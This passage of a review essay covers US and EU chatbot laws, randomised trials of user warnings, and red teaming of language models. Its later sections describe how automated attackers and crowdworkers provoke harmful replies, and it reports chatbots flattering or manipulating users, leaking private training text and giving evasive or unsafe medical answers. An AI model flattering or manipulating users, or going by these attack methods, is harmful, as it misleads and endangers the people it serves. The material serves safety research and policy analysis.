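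Under the California law, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child direct access to a crisis line. It must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that the child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. These rules are a little weaker than the one Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

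As written, SB 1119 also leaves a gap in protections for minors in the first half of 2027. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminders, but its own replacements start only on 1 July 2027. California bills normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, and SB 1119 sets no later date for the deletion. The suicide protocol and the general duty not to mislead people about talking to a human will remain.

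### How California's audit duty shrank

The audit clause in SB 1119 survived, but legislators weakened it during the summer.

| Provision | June 2026 draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | Every two years, and before some riskier changes |
| First audit | After the Attorney General issued audit rules | By 1 January 2029, or before first release if later |
| Smaller companies | No exemption listed | Exempt until 2032 if yearly revenue is below $500 million |
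| What the Attorney General receives | The full report | A summary, with the full report available "for cause" |
| Access for researchers | Anonymised, aggregated audit data | None |

The Attorney General's staff will usually read a company's summary of its own audit. A company officer must attest that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The public gets only a "high-level" summary on the company's website. Relying on the company's summary makes the audit less useful for supporting fines, since the Attorney General may need grounds for suspicion before seeing the evidence.

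SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit section, and the shorter one applies because Newsom signed another bill, AB 1405, on 9 September. The shorter version leaves out detailed rules on independence, such as a ban on making the auditor's pay depend on the result, presumably because AB 1405 regulates auditors separately. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors starting on that date. Companies must complete their first child safety audits by the same day, so many of the first auditors could do their work before they have to register.

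Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia. These two laws govern the auditors. A company needs an audit only if another law, such as SB 1119, requires one.

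Industry was divided over these bills. OpenAI supported SB 1119, AB 1405 and SB 813. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the two auditor laws because they would add Californian standards while national and international ones were still being developed. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called SB 1119's duties too prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network said they would cost startups disproportionately. For audits, the exemption until 2032 addresses much of the concern about startups, but it also covers small companies whose main product is companionship, and nothing suggests that their chatbots are safer.

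Some child safety advocates thought the bill was too weak. The California Legislature's *SB 1119*, which analyzes an early version of the bill that included annual audits, lists the Children's Advocacy Institute as an opponent. By July the institute was willing to support the bill if legislators strengthened it, but several later changes weakened it.

A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. The total rises with the number of children affected, which suits a product with many users. If a company gains $50 million from leaving out a safeguard, the maximum penalty exceeds that gain once a negligent violation affects more than 10,000 children or an intentional one affects at least 3,334. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent, can also sue for damages.

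### New York on companion chatbots

New York's older companion law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Companies must also remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human (WSHU, 2025). Unlike California's timed reminder, this one also covers adults. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which help fund suicide prevention.

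New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a very different law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and prohibits twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in natural language, with exceptions for limited uses such as customer service, so it applies to general chatbots like ChatGPT as well as products sold as companions.

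The prohibited features include flattery, encouragement of secrecy, sexually explicit material, anything that promotes or facilitates suicide, and outputs suggesting that the chatbot is human or has a personal relationship with the user. The company can offer these features only to users it has confirmed are not minors, using an accepted method of checking age. Adults who decline the check should therefore get the restricted version too.

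S9051B relies on prohibitions and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and does not require risk assessments, testing or audits. The Attorney General can also ask a court for damages, repayment of profits, or the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. Under the same calculation used for California, 2,000 violations could bring penalties of up to $50 million. The text is unclear on whether violations are counted per feature, per child or per message, so the total possible penalty depends on how a court counts them.

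The Attorney General must maintain a website for complaints about breaches, but a child who enjoys being flattered is unlikely to complain. The law does not require companies to test their chatbots. This matters less than it would if the law punished only known faults, because a company risks a penalty whether or not it looked for them. Even so, a company's lawyers have a reason to worry about what a thorough test would put on record.

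Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, calling the New York law the country's strongest on children's AI safety. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, so it is hard to say "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A comparison with California supports her, because New York's S9051B prohibits flattery or sycophancy without any threshold, whereas California's SB 1119 targets flattery that is excessive and out of proportion to the context. In a May memo quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the Business Council of New York State predicted that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly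 essential tools. This seems overstated for a product that answers homework questions plainly, but a cautious company might well find it cheaper to exclude minors than to police every reply.

One prohibition in New York's law could make minors less safe. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's health or well-being that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This limits the intimacy a companion can build up. It also means that if a girl mentions a suicide plan on Monday, the chatbot may not take it into account when she asks about medicines on Tuesday. California's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe, but New York's text has no such exception. The Attorney General can issue rules under the law and might use them to fix this problem.

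S9051B voids any contract term that waives a company's liability under the law, or shifts it to someone else in exchange for access to the product. A company could not escape a penalty by having users accept such a term when they open an account.

### Laws on frontier models

Both states also regulate developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, follow and publish a frontier safety framework. They must also publish a transparency report for each new model. Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* describes a further duty to send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

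The law therefore makes one of the four tools compulsory, but only for catastrophic risk, defined as a danger of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Suicides after separate conversations would not meet that definition, however many there were, and neither would harm to ten thousand people who each followed bad medical advice. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025) notes that the law puts no obligations on deployers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model.

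New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025), developers must prepare safety plans, report threatening incidents within 72 hours, and pay for a new regulatory office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could matter more than the wording of the duties, since a regulator with its own staff and income is more likely to read the plans. Fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state's cap would deter a company from a single breach worth $50 million to it, even if the fine were certain. These penalties can probably make developers publish documents, which costs little, but they give developers much less reason to delay a profitable model.

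### Australia's proposal

Australia has considered a duty that does not depend on the type of product. In November 2024 its government announced that it would legislate a "digital duty of care", requiring online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. At the end of 2025 it was still consulting on the design, so the duty had no legal force and chatbot companies could not be penalized under it.

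### The laws side by side

The table shows the laws as of early December 2026. "None" means the law does not require the tool, though a company may use it anyway.

| Law and products covered | Risk framework | Red teaming | Independent audit | Notice to users | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA: services with 45 million EU users | Yearly risk assessment and mitigation | None | Yearly | No chatbot warning | 6% of turnover | In force; applies to ChatGPT from January 2027 |
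| AI Act: most capable general-purpose models | Yes, for systemic risk | Yes | None; the Code adds outside evaluation | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force |
| AI Act: chatbots in general | None | None | None | That it is AI, unless obvious | 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force |
| SB 243: companion chatbots | Suicide protocol only | None | None | That it is AI; three-hour reminders for minors | No fine; private suits | In force; reminders deleted from January 2027 |
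| SB 1119: companion chatbots and children | Yes | Evaluations, method left open | Every two years | Periodic AI notice, usage reminders | $15,000 per child | Most duties from July 2027; audits by 2029 |
| SB 53: frontier models | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Method left to the developer | None | None | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's older companion law | Crisis protocol only | None | None | Every three hours | $15,000 a day | In force |
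| S9051B: chatbots and minors | None | None | None | None; bans posing as human | $25,000 per violation | From January 2027 |
| RAISE Act: frontier models | Safety plan for severe harm | Method left to the developer | None | None | $1 million, then $3 million | From January 2027 |

The companion chatbot laws already in force require notices and a crisis protocol, but they don't require companies to test either. A company could comply with SB 243 on paper while its chatbot stopped offering help late in a long conversation, and it might learn of the fault only from a lawsuit. The laws on frontier models do require developers to examine their models, but for disasters far removed from the harms most users encounter.

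Adults get much less protection than children. The assessments under SB 1119 cover the emotional and financial harms that chatbots plausibly cause, but only to minors. The Belgian man was in his thirties, and in California an adult in his position would be covered by the suicide protocol and might see a notice that the chatbot is artificial. In New York he would also get the reminders.

The largest omission is false information, because reliability was the most common complaint in the Reddit discussions of chatbots. The notices in the table are reminders that a chatbot is a machine or that a person has used it for a long time. None of these laws requires a company to warn adults that its chatbot can invent a court decision, the warning that Steven Schwartz said would have stopped him.

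## Experiments on users: whether warnings change what people do

Schwartz testified that a warning would have stopped him, and researchers have begun to run randomised trials to test whether warnings change what people do. The short notices that chatbot companies use have mostly had discouraging results, though some other kinds of help do better.

### What a warning has to achieve

Like other disclosures, a warning works only if the user notices it, understands it, believes it is relevant to the decision at hand and acts on it. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) takes this sequence from older research. Cleaveland and Newman pointed out that in 2023, users of Google's chatbot Bard had to open a separate FAQ page to learn about its limitations. Many of them probably never noticed the warning. Someone who sees "AI can make mistakes" under every answer may understand it without thinking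 that it applies to the answer they are reading.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the research on how people respond to chatbots' wrong answers. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). People can be sceptical and still rely on an answer, or check it and miss the error. Schwartz relied on a case he had failed to find elsewhere, so more scepticism alone might not have prevented his mistake.

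Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly. So when a warning has no effect, researchers usually can't tell whether people overlooked it, dismissed it, or tried to check the answer and failed.

### General warnings

Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) ran the most direct test of ChatGPT's own notice, reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each written to fit two possible diagnoses. The students chose a diagnosis, read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other one, and could then change their answer. One randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

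Kiyak and colleagues interpret this as a floor effect, meaning that the students already gave the advice so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the students averaged 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research on advice-taking. This explanation is plausible, but the trial could not test it because it had no group that started out trusting ChatGPT.

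The trial also provides weaker evidence than its title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the data are compatible with a warning that halves the odds of changing a diagnosis or one that more than doubles them. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, a student who changed was not necessarily making a mistake, so the trial measured how much students deferred to ChatGPT rather than overreliance.

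If the floor-effect explanation is right, the result may not apply to ordinary users. The students had medical training and had already committed to an answer. A person asking a chatbot about a rash usually has done neither and may start with much more trust, so a warning could have a larger effect.

But a warning about the model's mistakes would not prevent everything that goes wrong for such users. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public used chatbots to work through medical scenarios. The participants identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, although the same models identified them in 94.9% when tested alone. Much of the failure arose in the exchange between person and chatbot.

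Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) found a more encouraging result for a disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They recruited 400 people in the United States to answer logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the reasoning questions was wrong half the time. One group received plain advice. A second received the same advice with a sentence telling them to verify it because the chatbot might not know the full context. A third received advice with highlights on the words the model was uncertain about, and a fourth received an argument for an answer but not the answer itself.

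The table shows what people did on the reasoning questions when the advice contradicted their first answer.

| Form of advice | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implied answers protected people best from bad advice, but people who received them also seemed to reject more good advice. The disclaimer was the only aid that significantly improved the ratio between the two columns, from 1.17 to 1.62.

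Bo and colleagues compared this ratio twelve times, across the two tasks and several definitions of reliance, and that finding was the only significant one (p = 0.04). With so many comparisons, there is a fair chance that one would be significant by luck. On the bean task the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups in either task. The researchers also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the instruction to verify could only make them think again. Half of the participants finished in under ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a fixed disclaimer if they see it for long enough.

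### Why sources and specific descriptions do better

A general warning gives users the same reason to doubt every answer, including the correct ones. Something that helps them tell good answers from bad ones would be more useful. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations and links to sources do this. They asked 308 adults difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Some of the answers were wrong, and each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

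| What accompanied the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta's answers, whether or not the answers were right. A fluent paragraph can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. Sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, presumably because some people opened the links and found that they contradicted Theta. Adding an explanation removed most of the protection that sources gave against wrong answers.

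Even with sources alone, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. They clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time, and some wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. The same reaction would do more harm if a chatbot supplied invented or irrelevant ones. The error rates were high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

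People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one of Theta's answers included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not assigned them at random, so differences between the questions may account for some of the effect.

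Another approach is to tell people where a system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues report that when Cabrera and colleagues did this for AI tools in three domains, people detected errors better and relied on the tools more appropriately. By contrast, when Spearing and colleagues warned people that AI is generally an unreliable source, people became more sceptical, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them just as much. Describing likely failures directs people's limited attention to where checking is most useful.

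For a lawyer, such a notice might read: "This chatbot invents court decisions. Look up every citation in a legal database." It names the danger, the situation and the action. There is still little evidence for this approach. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the topic to see whether people examine answers more closely when the topic is riskier. The company would also have to update its notices whenever it changed the model.

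### Lessons before use

Short lessons can give more detail than a notice. Ayre, Taba and colleagues' *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* tested two of them on Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some watched a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, others saw a set of images, and a control group saw neither. The analysis covered 592 people. On a five-point scale, their intention to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions averaged 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. Their intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change.

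That selectivity is valuable because it suggests the lessons helped people distinguish between uses and did not simply put them off the product. But Ayre and colleagues measured what people said they would do. Someone with chest pain and no doctor available may not do what they said in a survey.

Lessons have done less well where researchers observed behaviour. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Puppart and Aru gave some high-school seniors a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations that were wrong half the time, and adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones. The lesson did not significantly reduce overreliance, and they found that it made students ignore more of the correct recommendations. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*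 (2026), by contrast, a literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Nobody has yet established which features make a lesson work.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared the standard disclaimer with much fuller information in an experiment with 500 participants. Four groups of American adults read a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example from a health conversation. Some of the cards dealt specifically with health risks, and some groups also learned how language models produce such errors. A fifth group saw only "AI can make mistakes".

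The cards lowered average trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. Explaining the mechanism made no clear difference. Zhou and colleagues had hoped the cards would make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot, but overall they did not. Confidence is an awkward measure of success, though, because people who learn that a tool is less reliable than they expected may sensibly feel less sure about using it. Participants who knew more about AI did gain confidence from the cards, while those who least enjoy analytical thinking lost some.

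The effect also depended on the task. After reading the cards, people shifted towards ordinary web search for medical questions and help living with an impairment, but they still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship. Information about risks therefore made the least difference for the kind of use that preceded the Belgian man's death.

### Warnings at the moment of manipulation

Users see a lesson or an opening screen before they know what will happen in the conversation. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is better to warn people when manipulation occurs. Its browser tool, represented by an animated dog, monitors a conversation and alerts the user to behaviour such as flattery or favouritism towards a brand. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them.

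Participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the tool and 53.7% with immediate alerts. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance, and neither did immediate alerts that required a written response, with which participants followed 63.0%. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate benefits from these two versions, so it does not show that simple alerts work better than alerts that require a response.

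The simple alerts changed participants' decisions, but participants who received alerts did not report more awareness of manipulation afterwards. Participants could also flag messages that seemed manipulative, and 80% of them never flagged a genuine case. Perhaps people treated an alert as a reason to turn down a recommendation without working out what was wrong with it. That may be enough to protect them as long as the tool is accurate, but it would also lead them to reject good advice after a false alarm.

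The tool is independent of the chatbot's maker, which makes sense if the maker profits from the manipulation. A company offering such alerts itself would first have to detect manipulation by its own chatbot. If it could do that reliably, it could often block or rewrite the message instead of warning the user.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

According to the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo, the reminder laws in New York and California are based on the idea that people will become less attached or dependent if they remember that the chatbot cannot feel emotion. An opinion article in Undark (2025) argues for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations instead of a single disclosure at the start. It also argues that chatbots should direct users who show signs of danger to human support. Repeating the reminder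 makes some sense because a user may have read the opening notice months before a crisis.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think the idea behind reminders is wrong. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026) summarises their argument. They cite studies showing that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a chatbot, as the Belgian man did, and become strongly attached anyway. They add that people may confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so reminders meant to weaken the attachment might strengthen it.

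They also fear that reminders could hurt isolated users. A person who feels that only the chatbot supports them may feel even more alone when told that it isn't a person. In the most extreme case, Campos-Castillo suggests, a user reminded that the companion doesn't exist in this reality might want to leave this reality to join it. She mentions a young person whose final message before suicide expressed a wish to join a chatbot.

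The first part of this argument is well supported, because a reminder can't inform people of something they already know. The part about suicide is much more speculative. One message shows that a user can have such a wish, but not that a reminder caused or strengthened it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo wrote an opinion paper and did not test reminders. They do not want to abolish reminders, and think they may be useful in less emotional conversations. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, reports that the two want research on the best wording and on how reminders affect emotional dependence.

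Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. One group saw no label. Another saw a banner throughout the conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group's banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth group's banner gave the same warning and added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

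The plain banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The warnings about flattery reduced trust in the chatbot by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, but they did not reliably make people less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. Their data rule out a gain in willingness to repair above that threshold for the plain banner, but the shorter flattery warning could have produced a gain slightly above it.

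One possible explanation is that the warnings did not change how understood and cared for people felt during the conversation. If flattery influences people through that feeling, a banner that makes them see the chatbot as less objective would not reduce that influence.

There appears to be no published trial of the timed reminders that the laws require. A constant banner is an imperfect substitute for a timed reminder, because people can stop noticing a banner within minutes, whereas a message after three hours interrupts them and might prompt them to stop chatting. The interruption could also be more distressing. People who talk to a companion chatbot for an hour every evening might never receive a three-hour reminder, even if they become very dependent on the chatbot.

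### The Berkeley centre's three practices

Cleaveland and Newman recommend that companies talk with users about risks, give them messages they can act on, and keep measuring whether the messages work. These recommendations come from research at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which Cleaveland directs.

The trials mostly support the advice to make messages actionable. People can use sources to check an answer, and descriptions of failures show them what to check, but the label "This chatbot is AI" gives them nothing to do. Zhou and colleagues cite similar evidence from health campaigns, a meta-analysis of 127 papers which found that frightening messages work better when they also help people understand how to respond.

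There is much less evidence about dialogue. Ayre and colleagues developed their lessons with consumers, and the lessons changed people's intentions, but the trial did not compare them with lessons written by experts alone. Dialogue would be especially useful for reminders, because isolated users could tell a company whether a proposed message would comfort them, annoy them or make them feel worse. Companies should probably ask them before sending millions of such messages.

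It matters that companies keep measuring a warning's effect after release, because an effect found in a ten-minute experiment may fade over time, which a test before release can't show. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people get used to repeated warnings, though more slowly when the warnings vary in appearance, and that people disregard a warning more often when it interrupts another task.

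A company that tests its warnings also has to measure whether they change behaviour, not only whether they lower trust. Warnings lowered trust in the trials by Ibrahim and by Zhou, and a company could have presented either result as a success. Blanchard and colleagues recommend checking, for example, whether people consult sources or revise an answer. They describe an experiment in which people enjoyed searching with a language model more even when it led them to less accurate decisions. They also point out that the company that posts a disclaimer usually advertises the product too, and that the advertising can suppress the doubt the disclaimer is supposed to raise. An honest test would therefore have to include the advertising along with the warning. Companies have some reason to run such tests, because a disclaimer may offer little legal protection. A Canadian tribunal has already held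 Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer.

### People in crisis and months of use

Most of these trials lasted less than half an hour and used paid volunteers who knew they were in a study. Legislators worry most about harms that develop under different conditions. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that relationships with chatbots take about a week of regular use to form, so participants in a single session have little attachment for a warning to weaken.

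Longer experiments were not designed to test warnings. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. With the relationship-seeking versions, people's sadness when conversations ended was about 6 percentage points higher, and they relied on the chatbot and confided in it more. Design choices can therefore affect attachment over several weeks. Researchers could add reminders to such an experiment to see whether they reduce the effect, but four weeks would still be short compared with the years someone may use a companion.

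None of these warning trials required participants to be in crisis, and researchers have good reasons to avoid provoking one. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed their chatbot to offer to skip any sensitive topic. The results therefore provide almost no evidence on whether a reminder would help or hurt a suicidal person. They also come mostly from adults, while the strictest reminder rules protect minors. Puppart and Aru studied high-school seniors, but the students were solving maths puzzles, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a lonely fourteen-year-old would react to a message about a companion chatbot.

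Studying rare harms also requires very large trials. Suppose that one user in 10,000 suffers serious harm in a year and that a reminder would halve this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 470,000 people in each group. The largest warning trial described above had 2,610 participants in total. Only a company with a very large number of users could run a trial that large, and the trial would need independent supervision and a plan for helping people as soon as they showed signs of danger.

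## Adversarial tests on models: what red teaming finds and misses

Researchers cannot ethically provoke a suicidal crisis to see how a chatbot responds, but a tester or a second language model can play a person in crisis. Red teaming can therefore uncover rare and serious faults before any user encounters them. It can prove that a fault exists but provides much weaker evidence that a chatbot is safe.

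### How an exercise works

The organisers first choose which harms to look for. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for this stage, including which version of the model to test, why this harm matters more than others and how much risk is acceptable. The maker of a companion chatbot might test for encouragement of self-harm and decide that one such reply in a simulated crisis will delay the release. If the company sets no threshold beforehand, its managers can decide that the results are good enough after seeing them.

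The organisers then recruit testers and write their instructions, which affect the outcome. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and then ran 22,500 automated attacks, varying only the instructions for each model. Naming a different type of harm in the instructions shifted the odds of a harmful reply by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for testing a different model. An exercise may therefore find few failures partly because of what the organisers asked for.

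Testers or a program write prompts or hold whole conversations with the model, and a person or another program judges the replies. Developers try to fix the faults by retraining the model, removing harmful examples from its training data or blocking certain replies. When they test again, they need the old prompts to check that the known faults are gone, and new ones to check that the fix works beyond those exact examples.

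Companies also need to retest prompts that caused no trouble before. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) put 376 medical prompts to four versions of ChatGPT. The oldest, GPT-3.5, answered 279 of them appropriately, but on 81 of those (29%) a newer version gave an inappropriate answer. Chance probably explains some of these reversals, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Still, a company that retested only the prompts GPT-3.5 had failed would have missed all 81.

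### From crowdworkers to automated attackers

Two papers from 2022 established the main methods. One of them, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), describes how researchers at the AI company DeepMind automated red teaming. One language model wrote 500,000 questions, a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model answered them, and a classifier, a program trained to recognise offensive text, flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%. The researchers then trained the question writer to provoke offensive replies, and its most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time. But 78% of that version's questions contained the same word, so it was mostly exploiting one weakness.

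The automated tests also found faults unrelated to offensive language. The chatbot repeated private text from its training data and gave out real hospital telephone numbers as its own. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made further ones more likely, so the researchers recommended ending such conversations early.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 American crowdworkers to get harmful replies from Anthropic's models, which came in three sizes with four levels of safety measures. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend. Testers found it hardest to attack models that generated sixteen replies and offered only the two least harmful, but these models often avoided harm by being evasive. A company that counts only harmful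 replies could therefore mistake an unhelpful chatbot for a well-designed one, even though a user in danger needs more help than an evasive answer provides.

The best-known public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the organisers' report that 2,244 people tested eight models over two and a half days, producing more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that supplied models. CyberScoop reported that the event exposed wide gaps in the safety systems of models then on the market. With more than 165,000 messages in total, conversations averaged about ten messages each, so the event mostly tested short exchanges.

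Experts, the public and automated systems tend to miss different problems. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and often stuck to subjects where it was easy to get harmful replies. Experts had more time, in two cases six or seven months, and explored difficult risks in more depth, but the company's choice of experts influenced which risks they studied. Automated tests are easy to repeat on a large scale, but Perez and colleagues warn that a biased question generator will produce too few questions on some subjects and a poor classifier will miss failures.

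Most red-teaming research now focuses on automated methods. Of the 228 works in the 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues, 190 describe automated methods and 38 describe manual exercises. These are counts of publications, so they do not show how companies divide their testing between the two. The automated attacker often adjusts its prompts in response to the chatbot's replies, and another model scores the result. Public events have also changed. A later DEF CON challenge asked participants to find major flaws in a model instead of one-off failures, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

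### Clinicians and medical answers

Much early red teaming looked for insults, hate speech and help with violence. More recent studies also examine how chatbots answer ordinary people who ask for help. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four public chatbots in late 2024 on 222 collected questions of the kind that people type into a search engine, such as how to treat a baby's fever. Physicians judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

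The physicians found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of those from Meta's Llama. The test also included Google's Gemini and GPT-4o. Between 5% and 13% of answers were unsafe, meaning they could harm a patient who followed them. Companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but newer models may still have the same types of fault. In one type, the chatbot answers without first asking for a fact that could change the advice, such as whether the patient has gone through menopause.

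Draelos and colleagues call this study red teaming, although nobody in it was trying to trick the chatbots. That makes it more relevant to ordinary users than a contest between hackers. In a more adversarial study, Chang and colleagues had 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals write prompts. They found 20.1% of 1,504 answers inappropriate, and about half of those contained factual errors. However, many prompts presented the user as a doctor, so the result is less informative about how chatbots answer patients who ask for themselves.

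### Simulated patients and long conversations

A chatbot can get a question about fever wrong in a single answer, but emotional harm may build up over weeks. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) examined VERA-MH, a test in which a language model plays a user who may be suicidal. They generated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The simulated users differed in how much danger they were in and how openly they spoke about it. Judges assessed whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user towards human help, remained supportive and respected the limits of an AI system.

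Their purpose was to find out whether judges could apply these criteria consistently, not to rank the chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and a language model rated it separately using the same form. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an earlier version of the test, in which clinicians often disagreed. The AI judge was also more lenient than the clinicians. It never rated the chatbot's behaviour "actively damaging", while clinicians did so 7% of the time.

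The table compares agreement in several exercises. The decimal figures are corrected for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The percentages are not corrected.

| Exercise | What the judges rated | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
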